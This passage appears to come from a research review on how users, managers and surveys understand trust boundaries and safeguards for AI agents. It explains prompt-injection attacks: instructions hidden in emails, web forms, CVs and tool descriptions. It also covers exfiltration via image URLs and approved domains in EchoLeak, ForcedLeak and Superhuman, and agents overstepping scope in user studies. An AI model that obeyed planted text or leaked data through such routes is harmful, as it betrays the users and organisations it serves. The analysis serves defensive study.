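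People who switch off prompts may still be supervising. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports other Anthropic figures, in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That could be sensible for a coding agent whose changes are easy to undo. It would work less well for the coffee company, because the clerk can't stop an email that has already been sent.

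### One dangerous command among many

To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

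The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Willison pointed out that auto mode would still let 11% through. People would have added little protection, since the testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

Refusals of the dangerous prompt fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the best direct evidence for approval fatigue in agents, since a tester presumably knows as much about shell commands at the end of a session as at the start. It would be more convincing if Anthropic had described how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly fast clickers, the drop would partly reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

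Anthropic had an interest in the result because it published the experiment to justify switching customers from human approval to its own classifier. The testers also had no code or data of their own to lose. Real developers might do better when the files are theirs, although they may also feel safe because they know the project well. Even so, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction before a company could rely on it.

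The experiment doesn't distinguish people who didn't read the prompts from people who read them but didn't understand them. A company would need to know which happened, because fewer prompts might help the first group, while clearer prompts might help the second.

### Agents turned against their users

A command on a screen at least shows what will happen. The coffee company's clerks have a harder problem, because their assistant has already read a stranger's message that altered its work, and it presents that work as normal. To study this, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab for *Are You Sure?*. They recruited 303 people online, nearly nine in ten of them with a degree, and gave each person three realistic tasks from a set of nine. The researchers did not tell participants that every task included an attack on the agent.

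The researchers use "trust boundary" in yet another sense, for three things a user expects of an agent. Five tasks broke the expectation that the agent perceives authentic information, by hiding instructions in a job advertisement, a CV, a medical questionnaire, a code comment and a web page. Three tasks concerned the agent's memory. In one, a poisoned guide in its knowledge base led it to recommend a malicious software package. In another, it copied information about a user's heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking. In the third, an email contained instructions to collect personal information from other messages, send it to the attacker and delete the evidence. The last task concerned the agent's actions and used a taxi tool whose description included an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fare.

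Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable". Li and colleagues counted "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack, and counted participants as correctly identifying it only if they also described how it worked. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it.

The paper's summary applies these figures to participants in general, but perception rates were higher in the groups that received stronger warnings. Another part of the paper reports that 85 of 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. The summary's percentages probably count tasks rather than people, since 8.6% matches 47 of the disclaimer group's 549 tasks but no whole number of its 183 people. If so, participants in that group noticed something odd in about one compromised task in twelve, while 28% of all participants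 noticed something at least once.

Some of the attacks were hard to notice. The mail agent deleted its traces, and a participant comparing taxi fares had to check the competitor's price independently to detect the attack. The study also had no control group with uncompromised agents, so nobody knows how often people would have answered "unsure" when nothing was wrong. The results show how rarely this kind of review catches an attack, but they don't show that participants were careless.

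#### Experts

Li and colleagues argue that technical experts are often more susceptible to attacks because they judge the quality of an agent's work and take its process for granted. In the disclaimer group, people with advanced technical experience noticed 6.8% of attacks and the others noticed 9.6%. If these are again shares of tasks, they correspond to 14 of 207 and 33 of 342. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four, so this is weak evidence that experts are more susceptible.

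The gap was in the same direction under both stronger warnings. In the task with the poisoned guide, none of the experts noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others. But only about 60 people in the disclaimer group did each task, so a few answers could change that result. The safer conclusion is that expertise didn't help much. An IT specialist at the coffee company would need a reason beyond software expertise to question a wiki page.

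#### Warnings

A second group saw a small reminder beside every response, and they noticed 20.0% of attacks. For a third group, a dialog interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious and required them to acknowledge it. They noticed 25.0% and correctly identified 17.2%. (The methods section describes three groups of about 100 people, but the results use groups of 183, 60 and 60. If people moved between groups after random assignment, the comparison is less reliable.)

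The dialog helped most when people could check the output easily. It raised the share who noticed from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters, but only from 9.3% to 15% for the mail agent. A clerk can quickly spot a strangely spelled word in a letter, but checking whether an email was genuine takes much longer. The dialog would therefore help less at a company whose assistant mainly handles email.

A real product would also have to detect the suspicious output before it could interrupt anyone, so this kind of human review depends on a filter. Some participants who missed the attack said the alerts had made them trust the system more, because the warnings made them feel protected.

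#### Training

The researchers recommend simulated attacks as training. In the two groups with stronger warnings, more than 90% of participants who perceived an attack said they would be more cautious in future. But the experiment had no training group and no later test. The task questionnaires had also described the attacks and asked how serious they were before the final survey asked about caution, so "yes" was a fairly obvious answer. Practice attacks may still work, but this experiment shows only that people who have just noticed an attack say they will be more careful.

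#### Did beliefs make a difference?

HAT-Lab is one of the few studies that recorded beliefs before testing behaviour. At the start, 97.0% of participants had at least moderate trust in AI systems to do tasks accurately, and 75.9% said they often or always checked the output. People who later perceived an attack had started with slightly lower trust than those who did not (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). But people with high and low initial trust noticed almost the same share of attacks, 8.33% and 8.21% respectively. Initial confidence and self-reported checking made no clear difference either.

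Trust during the task mattered more. People who distrusted the agent's work noticed 23.19% of attacks, while the rest noticed 7.02%. But participants rated their trust after seeing the output, so noticing something odd may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust helping them notice it. A general attitude to AI is also a poor measure of a folk model. Asking participants who could have written the text in the agent's knowledge base would have tested something closer to what they needed to know.

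### Rules that people write in advance

If people approve too much under pressure, letting them set permissions beforehand seems sensible. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent took 11 actions that the day's tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

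One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let eight actions through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven unwanted ones. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% for those who approved each action and 53.9% for those who had help from the model. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between writing rules and approving each action remained statistically significant.

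The rules failed because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so the agent requested approval during the day, and they usually gave it. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The table shows how often participants approved each unwanted action when the agent asked.

| Unwanted action | Approved every action | A model chose what to ask | Wrote own rules |
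|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The last column exaggerates the difference because it leaves out people who had already chosen "never". Even with them included, 19 of the 35 people who wrote rules let the agent read private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 who approved every action. Yan can't say why. People who chose "ask" may have found the later prompt less important because they felt they had already taken a precaution.

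Private information is the clearest case of people saying one thing and doing another. Every private-data action in the simulated day was unwanted, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks. Ten participants chose "never" and 23 chose "ask", which was reasonable because they didn't yet know which actions would come up. But before the day began, participants had also said how they wanted the agent to handle particular actions. In 56 cases, the agent later asked about an unwanted action that the participant had answered "never" to, and participants approved 24 of them. The 61.7% of practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they would never grant access to sensitive data might also relax that rule if a request looked useful.

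Writing rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but it didn't reliably save time once setup was included. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, including the group that blocked the least. A company will therefore learn little about how much control its clerks have over the assistant by asking whether they feel in control.

Yan added 19 people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. The result was much the same without them, though that leaves only 16 people in the group. The study also used an imaginary day in which the agent overstepped without an attacker's involvement. An attacker would try to make the unwanted action look like part of the job, which would probably make it harder to refuse.

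For the coffee company, whether a rule is "ask" or "never" matters more than who writes it. If the assistant must ask before writing to a new address, a busy clerk has to decide whether to allow it. If the scope configuration allows replies only to the address on the customer's record, a reply to the stranger is already ruled out before the stranger's email arrives.

### When to interrupt

Prompts might work better if they came at more useful moments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents, and seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. The researchers then wrote a program that schedules confirmation requests by comparing the time a person needs to check the work with the time the agent would need to redo it if an early mistake went unnoticed. Even an agent that gets 90% of its steps right will complete ten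 steps without an error only about 35% of the time.

Forty-eight people from a university community tested the program by supervising agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Everybody tried both methods. Checking at intermediate points cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. It saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early but took slightly longer when the mistake came late. Each check was also quicker, because people had only a few recent steps to consider.

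This is encouraging for ordinary mistakes. Participants mostly said the interruptions didn't disrupt their work, which suggests that people dislike pointless prompts more than prompts in general. But six of the seven trials each person completed contained an error, so they had good reason to look carefully. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to what a clerk would experience.

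Zhou and colleagues also measure only time and assume that the agent can redo a faulty step, but redoing a step can't reverse a theft of customer records. Under a schedule designed to stop attacks, the system would have to ask the user before every action that can't be undone, however reliable the agent usually is, and show where the information behind the action came from.

Their participants also sometimes misjudged which tasks were risky. Many considered filling a shopping cart trivial and expected fewer checks, although agents often failed at it. If clerks decide when to look closely, they will probably do so for large refunds but not for routine address changes.

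### An experiment on the people who choose safeguards

The people in these experiments supervised agents that someone else had chosen and connected. Yan's participants came closest to configuring one, with four rules for an imaginary day. None of the experiments tests how a manager decides whether the coffee company's assistant may read the service mailbox, or whether it has runtime approval, a filter or a fixed list of recipients. That manager doesn't face repeated approval prompts, so approval fatigue is unlikely to explain the decision. A mistaken belief might explain it, but so might the price or the launch date.

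An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would recruit people who had approved an AI product for their employer in the past year and give each a description of an assistant like the coffee company's. Participants would first list everyone whose text could reach the model, so that their beliefs were recorded before they had made a choice they might want to justify.

Half the participants would then read a page showing how a customer's email can redirect the assistant. The other half would read an equally long page about suppliers leaking data, so that both groups spent the same time thinking about security. Everyone would then list the possible writers again, which would show whether the first page had changed what people believed.

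Participants would then spend a fixed budget on safeguards, each with a realistic price and staff-time requirement. Half of each group would receive a product that restricts outgoing mail to known customers by default, and they could remove the restriction. The other half would have to add it if they wanted it. The researchers would build each chosen configuration and attack it with the same set of planted emails, since a manager can buy several safeguards and still leave the important attack route open.

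If beliefs matter, managers who read about the customer's email should restrict outgoing mail more often than those who didn't, whatever the default. If the default matters more, most managers will keep it, including those who can now explain the attack. Suppose 30% would choose the restriction without the explanation. The researchers would then need about 160 managers in each group, 320 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. That is more people than HAT-Lab had, and managers are harder to recruit than online volunteers.

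A pretend budget would still be a weakness, because participants wouldn't lose real customers if an imaginary assistant refused to send mail. A supplier could run a better version with real administrators, randomly varying the explanation on its setup page and recording which settings were still in place three months later. Suppliers already have the settings data, as Anthropic's figures on permission rules show. The supplier would have to be willing to publish the result even if the explanation led customers to switch off features the supplier wanted them to use.

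## Surveys of organisations and how far to trust them

Managers are hard to recruit for experiments, but thousands have answered questionnaires about AI security. In 2026, research firms and trade associations published figures on how many organisations had experienced an incident involving an agent, which controls they had, and how confident respondents felt. The samples are much larger than those in the interviews. But companies that sell AI security products paid for most of the surveys, and the published questions barely cover which data people trust.

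### The official figures

The most careful sample is in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The research firm Ipsos drew businesses at random from a commercial database and questioned 2,112 of them between August and December 2025, mostly by phone. At each business it spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security.

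About one business in five (21%) had adopted some AI tools, as had 45% of large businesses. Ipsos asked businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were actively considering it whether they had security practices or processes to manage its risks. Of these, 24% did, 38% planned to within a year and 31% had no plans. Some of the businesses without safeguards were not yet using AI, so the share with safeguards is probably higher among actual users. But the question also covers very weak measures. The coffee company could truthfully answer yes if its only safeguard was a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot.

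Surveys with good samples can still give different results when their questions differ. In the *UK business data survey 2026* (2026), another government survey, 41% of businesses that handled digitised data used AI for at least one purpose. Businesses that handled digitised data made up 86% of the total, so at least 35% of all businesses used AI, compared with DSIT's 21%. A manager who writes adverts with a chatbot may say the business uses AI for at least one purpose but not that it has "adopted" AI tools.

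Ipsos also held 44 longer interviews, two of which bear on folk models. One charity preferred "closed-source" AI because it believed this kept its data in-house. That folk model is mistaken, because closed source only means that the developer keeps the code private and doesn't determine where the data goes. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business had adopted customer-management software without multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. The interviewee understood the problem and raised it during implementation, but the company went ahead.

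### Incident rates from 20% to 88%

Estimates of how many organisations have had a security incident involving an agent vary widely. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports the lowest figure. The highest come from a press release by the software company Gravitee, carried by CIO Dive (2026), and a survey by the data-management company AvePoint, described by Sivesind (2026) in *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says*.

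The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry association, ran two of the surveys in between. It ran one for the security company Zenity and announced the results in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). It ran the other for Token Security, which sells software for controlling agents' access (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Each sponsor paid for its survey and helped write the questionnaire.

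Two more surveys asked about near misses. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September on research by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for Cequence, a security supplier. Netskope, another security supplier, supported Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counted | Share |
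|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 164 security and data leaders, August–September 2025 | A "security incident related to AI agents", with no time limit | 19.5% |
| Cybersecurity Insiders, for Netskope | 1,253 security and IT professionals, early 2026 | An AI-related near miss involving exposure of sensitive data | 39% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
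| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| EMA, for Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, published August–September 2026 | An agent acting outside its intended scope, including near misses | 65% |
| Gravitee | Two samples, partly from December 2025 | A security or privacy incident, "experienced or suspected", in the past year | 88% |
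| AvePoint | 750 enterprise leaders, published June 2026 | At least one agent-related security incident in the past year | 88.4% |

Much of the spread could come from what people count. Suppose the coffee company's assistant tries to open the payroll folder and the server blocks it. EMA would count that as a near miss, but NeuralTrust's respondents might well not call it an incident. If a clerk suspects that planted text caused a strange reply but nobody can confirm it, only Gravitee's wording clearly covers the case. "Breach" is narrower still, since it usually means that somebody got unauthorised access to data or systems, yet NeuralTrust asked about a "security incident" and called the same answers "breaches" in its summary.

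Surveys can also define the technology loosely. The 65% figure in Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers incidents involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", so some respondents may have included a scheduled script that moves files without using a language model.

Reported incident rates also depend on which organisations are surveyed. In NeuralTrust's sample, 46% of organisations had not started using agents, so most of them were unlikely to have had an incident. Across the whole sample, 19.5% (32 organisations) reported one. If all 32 were among the 89 or so that had at least begun a pilot, the rate for that group was 36%. EMA, by contrast, surveyed only organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents.

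Agents spread quickly in late 2025, which may explain part of the rise from NeuralTrust's figure to Token Security's. It can't easily explain why Gravitee's figure is much higher than Token Security's, because Gravitee's survey came a month earlier. Shadow AI Watch describes Gravitee's samples as 919 participants plus 750 technology executives surveyed in December 2025.

The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys are the closest to a fair comparison, since the same association questioned similar kinds of people a few months apart. Their results still differ by 18 percentage points. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6.5 points between random samples of this size, so the cause is probably the wording, the growth in agents or who replied.

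Gravitee's incident rate for agents alone is higher than the rates two other surveys found for incidents of every kind. DSIT found that 43% of businesses, and 69% of large ones, had identified any breach or attack in the past year, including phishing emails. The Ponemon Institute's *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026) reported a rate of 87% for security incidents of all types, from ransomware to stolen devices. Gravitee's respondents may have been unusually heavy users of agents, but the inclusion of "suspected" incidents probably explains much of its higher rate. AvePoint's nearly identical figure doesn't confirm Gravitee's, since two surveys with different questions can easily produce the same number.

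### What the sponsors gain

Every sponsor in the table sells something a worried company might buy. A sponsor can influence a survey without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, the people to invite or the headline figure. In the Zenity survey, 53% said agents exceeded their permissions occasionally or sometimes. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, presumably because only 8% had answered "never".

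Cybersecurity Insiders likewise states that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. But only 67% of respondents said they would find out from the logs or had no visibility at all, and another 24% said they could prevent some risky actions beforehand. The report also states that 17% of those with a near miss changed nothing. Its chart adds up only if that is 17% of all respondents, which is more than two in five of those with a near miss. Unlike the first error, this one makes companies look better than they are.

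NeuralTrust sells protection for agents but published the lowest incident rate, so commercial interest doesn't always push the figure up. It interpreted the low rate as "the calm before acceleration". A supplier can argue from a high rate that the danger has arrived, or from a low one that customers still have time to prepare, so the raw percentages are more useful than the sponsors' explanations of them.

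### What a margin of error leaves out

Survey reports often include a margin of error, which can make a doubtful sample look scientific. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

It is largest when *p* is 50%. For the 418 people in the Token Security survey, this gives

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 418) ≈ 4.8 percentage points

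If the sample were random, the true rate would probably be within five points of the reported 65%. That margin covers only random sampling error and doesn't account for who was invited or who replied.

Suppose a surveyor writes to 11,000 companies, and 30% of them have had an incident with an agent. Those companies find the subject interesting, so 8% of them reply, compared with 2% of the others. That produces 264 replies from companies with an incident and 154 from the rest. Of the 418 replies, 63% report an incident, which is more than double the true rate. The calculated margin of error would still be under five percentage points.

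Reply rates this low are realistic. Ponemon Institute got usable answers from 3.3% of the 56,779 people on its initial list. Surveys could also undercount incidents. DSIT warns that organisations that have had serious incidents may be less willing to take part, and that organisations can't report attacks they haven't noticed.

Cybersecurity Insiders reports a margin of ±2.8 points, which is what the standard formula gives for a random sample of 1,253 people. It mentions "a stratified sampling approach" but doesn't explain where it found its respondents. DSIT surveyed more organisations, 2,112 businesses, but reports a margin of up to ±2.6 points because it allows for the weighting that makes its sample resemble British business as a whole. It also declines to compare its results with the government's surveys from 2012 to 2015, which used a self-selecting online sample with too many large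 businesses. The commercial surveys have much the same weakness.

### Confident about what?

Confidence varies as much as incident rates, even among surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance. In its survey for Token Security, 68% were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents. In its survey for Zenity, 16% were highly confident of detecting threats specific to agents. In a third survey, of more than 285 respondents for the identity-software company Strata Identity, only 18% of security leaders were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents (*Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance*, 2026). These answers can all be true, because a company may have a complete list of its agents but be unable to tell whether one has followed an outsider's instructions.

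The sponsors prefer to contrast respondents' confidence with what happened at their companies. Token Security points out that 82% of respondents had found previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% were confident. At least half the sample must have said both. But companies find unknown agents only if they look for them, so these discoveries may reflect proper searching, and some of the confident respondents may have been right.

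Token Security's chief executive says that security leaders often claim visibility at first, then change their answer as the conversation goes deeper. They may be thinking of the products they approved and forgetting an agent that a developer runs on a laptop. The chief executive has a product to sell, but the account is plausible.

EMA's results are harder to dismiss. In its survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 32.7% followed the principle of least privilege when granting access. At least 61% must therefore have been confident without following the principle, though "somewhat confident" is a low bar. TechInformed adds that just over a third knew of no out-of-scope action by their agents and only 1% were unsure. Since 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, some of those who knew of no such action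 may have had agents they didn't know about.

In AvePoint's survey, more than four in five organisations were confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data through AI, but up to 72% of these had experienced such an incident in the past year. A company that has just fixed a leak can reasonably report both a past incident and current confidence.

Companies' answers about controls show that many still depend on people. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of the Token Security respondents require human approval, 24% log the action and 11% block it automatically. In Cybersecurity Insiders' survey, the most common way of enforcing AI security policy was written rules that rely on employees to comply (31%). NeuralTrust found that 38% of organisations had role-based access control and 27% had filters for prompt injection. None of these surveys tested whether the controls worked.

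Some companies leave security to their suppliers, though not always because they trust them. Cybersecurity Insiders reports that 28% rely entirely on a supplier's own security for AI traffic between machines. DSIT found that only 15% of businesses, and 48% of large ones, formally review the risks from their immediate suppliers. In Ponemon Institute's survey, 32% said that lacking the expertise to check suppliers' claims was one of their three main difficulties with AI security technology. Such a company may appear to trust a product while having serious doubts about its supplier.

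### The gap between executives and staff

The most relevant finding for folk models is a disagreement between people at different levels of seniority. In November 2025, Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,878 IT and security practitioners for the software company OpenText. It asked whether their organisation had any tools or processes to deal with "AI-generated or AI-assisted threats", and gave as examples data leakage through the misuse of tools and manipulation of a model by prompt injection. Of the respondents it classed as C-level, 65% said yes, compared with 35% of staff and technicians.

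If such a gap exists within a company, it could affect what the company buys next. The coffee company's service manager might refuse to pay for limits on outgoing mail because they think a filter deals with prompt injection. The technician, however, may know that the filter checks only the website's chat window.

Ponemon Institute's own report compares all the higher-ranking respondents with all the others, without matching them by employer, so the gap could partly be a difference between companies. *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts*, an article in *Security Management*, a magazine of the security professionals' association ASIS, describes the two groups as being "in the same organization", which the report doesn't say.

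The label "C-level" is also misleading, because it includes everyone from supervisor upwards. That group is 56% of the sample, but only 6% were executives or vice-presidents. The other group includes administrative staff and consultants, who may never have seen the company's security tools. Only 7% of that group answered "unsure", but people often answer "no" about things they have never come across.

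The two groups may also have understood the question differently. An "AI-assisted threat" could mean a phishing email that a criminal wrote with a chatbot. A supervisor thinking of the company's email security product would say yes, a technician thinking of planted instructions would say no, and both could be right. Supervisors might also count a product the company has bought but not yet switched on.

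Other explanations look weaker. Sampling error for a comparison of groups this large is only about four points either way. Location can't explain much, since the share answering yes ranged only from 47% in Latin America to 57% in North America. Staff weren't more negative about everything, either. Among respondents whose organisations took a risk-based approach to AI, 45% of staff reported secure management of the data used to train and run AI, compared with 27% of the higher-ranking group.

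The groups also differed on matters of opinion, where not knowing about a particular tool is less likely to affect the answer. In the higher-ranking group, 56% said that AI systems will one day be able to make autonomous decisions that avoid misuse, compared with 40% of staff. Staff were more likely to say that AI governance needs human oversight because attackers adapt so fast (55% against 46%). These gaps are smaller, but they suggest that people at different levels do think about AI differently.

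The widest gap concerned written policies. Of those whose organisations took a risk-based approach, 81% of the higher-ranking group but only 41% of staff said their organisation created policies and procedures for using AI. Staff may simply not know about policies that do exist, but that is not very reassuring, because a policy can't guide people who have never heard of it, whereas a limit on outgoing mail works whether or not staff know about it.

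### Asking who can write to the data

None of the published questions from these surveys covers whose text an agent reads, and the practitioner survey on permissions didn't cover it either. Cybersecurity Insiders came close when it asked which internal systems AI tools could write to, and 40% of respondents named email. It could also have asked who else can write to those systems.

When NeuralTrust asked which risks worried people most, data leakage came first at 62%, and 58% chose prompt injection. Choosing prompt injection from a list is much easier than thinking of it, and only one of the 28 independent developers in China had raised it unprompted. A security chief can also worry about prompt injection without realising that the company wiki could carry it.

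Three questions would get closer to what people believe about their own data:

1. Think of the AI tool at your organisation that reads the most messages or documents. Who could write something that it might read? *(Open answer first, then a list: employees, contractors, customers, suppliers, anyone with an email address, don't know.)*
2. The tool reads an email from a stranger and a page on your intranet. Each tells it to send a file to an outside address. Which instruction might it follow? *(The email's, the page's, either, neither, don't know.)*
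3. After reading a message from outside, could the tool email a new address without a person's approval? How do you know? *(I have seen the setting, a colleague told me, the supplier says so, I am assuming.)*

A respondent who answers "the email's" to the second question probably trusts internal data. One who answers "neither" may trust the model or a filter, or may know that the tool can't send files. The third question would help to identify this last case. The second question has to come after the first because it reveals the attack. The questions name one tool because people may otherwise think only of the products they approved.

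The surveys also avoid the term "trust boundary", which specialists use in several senses. When Ipsos tested its questionnaire, respondents often didn't know what "pseudonymisation" meant and some interviewers struggled to pronounce it, so DSIT removed the word.

The best survey would ask one executive and one technician at each company the same questions about the same tool, and then check the tool's settings. Suppose 200 companies took part, and in 50 of them only the executive thought that outgoing mail needed approval, while in 20 only the technician did. If executives and technicians were equally likely to think so, an imbalance that large would occur less than one time in a thousand. The settings would then show who was right at each company.

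## Incidents in which outside text entered a trusted workspace

Surveys count incidents, but a detailed report on a single product can show how outside text reached a model and why the checks didn't stop it. In most of the good reports from 2025 and 2026, researchers demonstrated that an attack worked and told the supplier. At least one report describes an attack on people who hadn't agreed to take part.

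### Six questions to ask of each report

1. Which input did the system treat as trusted?
2. On what ground? It may have come from an internal database or a familiar web address, or perhaps nobody considered the question.
3. What authority did the system have?
4. Which safeguard was already there?
5. What did the supplier change afterwards?
6. Does the report include direct evidence of what anyone believed, such as a design document or a reply to a complaint?

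Even a report that thoroughly covers the questions about the system may reveal nothing about what its developers believed, because a developer may connect a mailbox despite knowing that strangers can write to it.

### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, Teams chats and internal websites and copying relevant passages into the model's context. In January 2025, Aim Labs, a security company's research team, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this data by sending an email. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

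*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked. An attacker's email containing planted instructions sat in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal material, followed the instructions, and put sensitive information from that material into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker.

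"Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. They only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. Ravia's team made retrieval more likely by writing a long email with sections on several subjects that staff often ask about.

Microsoft had put a classifier in front of the model to catch planted instructions, so somebody there expected hostile text in the mailbox. The classifier missed this email because the instructions seemed to be for the human recipient and the email never mentioned AI. Microsoft also removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but the filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link.

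Another safeguard limited the web domains from which the page could load images. Most of these belonged to Microsoft, which had good reason to trust its own servers. But one of them, a Teams service, would fetch an outside address on request, and outsiders could use it too. The browser therefore contacted an approved Microsoft server, which passed the data to the attacker.

Ravia thinks the central weakness, which he calls an "LLM scope violation", was that an outside email could direct the model to internal data. This is much the same as Hardy's confused deputy, since Copilot used the employee's access on behalf of a stranger.

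The report contains no internal messages or design documents from Microsoft. The safeguards suggest that the product's designers didn't simply trust internal data. They may have thought a filter and some limits on output would be enough, or they may have had doubts and released the product anyway.

Customers' beliefs could have made little difference to whether the attack worked. Ravia writes that, as far as his team knows, no administrator setting would have prevented it. A company that understood prompt injection could have declined to buy Copilot, or reduced the damage by restricting the files Copilot could reach, but its understanding would not otherwise have protected it.

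EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in use. The basic method was not new. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

Willison reported that in August 2024 Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Google AI Studio, a tool for trying out Google's models, by giving it a set of employee reviews. One review contained planted instructions that made the model send summaries of all the files to an outside server. A manager would naturally consider a folder of staff reviews internal, even though each employee may have written part of it.

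### ForcedLeak: a web form that fed a customer database

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce product lets companies build AI agents that use those records. A feature called Web-to-Lead puts a form on a company's website and saves each submission as a sales lead. In July 2025, Noma Security reported a flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, that could let an outsider use the form to steal data. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

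In the demonstration The Hacker News (2025) describes, the outsider wrote instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process the lead, it carried out both the employee's request and the planted instructions. It looked up sensitive information about leads and sent it out in a request for an image, much as Copilot did.

Of these cases, this one most resembles the free-text field in the coffee company's database. A stranger wrote the text, and saving it in Salesforce did not make it more trustworthy, but the employee saw it as a record in the company's own system, perhaps next to records that colleagues had typed.

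Salesforce limited where the page could send data, but one of the approved domains had expired and was for sale for as little as $5. Salesforce recovered the domain and began blocking its agents from sending output to addresses outside an approved list. It described the new control as protection for data "after a successful prompt injection". This wording is direct evidence that Salesforce expected some injections to succeed by September 2025, but it doesn't show what the designers had assumed when they let the agent read the form.

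Salesforce's customers were also advised to search existing leads for suspicious instructions and to check new submissions, The Hacker News reports. A company that thought of its leads as internal data would see less reason to do this, so deployers' beliefs could matter more here than they did with EchoLeak.

News coverage made it harder to tell that this was a demonstration. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* opens with a summary describing the attack as having stolen data, then says it "could have been used" to do so. SecurityWeek also reports that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform. Noma therefore had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw, although Salesforce's repairs show that it was real.

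A similar mistake appeared in the email app Superhuman. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison describes how an outsider's email could make the app's assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an online form. The app allowed images from a Google domain where anyone can also create a form. Superhuman treated the problem as urgent and fixed it.

Copilot, Agentforce and Superhuman each had a list of approved destinations, and each list included at least one address through which an outsider could receive data. If a supplier tells the coffee company that its assistant can contact only approved sites, the company should ask who else can use those sites. A customer's own settings may not prevent a leak either. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates an attack on Rovo, an agent for workplace documents and task lists, that bypassed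 an organisation-wide control on web searches.

### Cline: an attack that reached users

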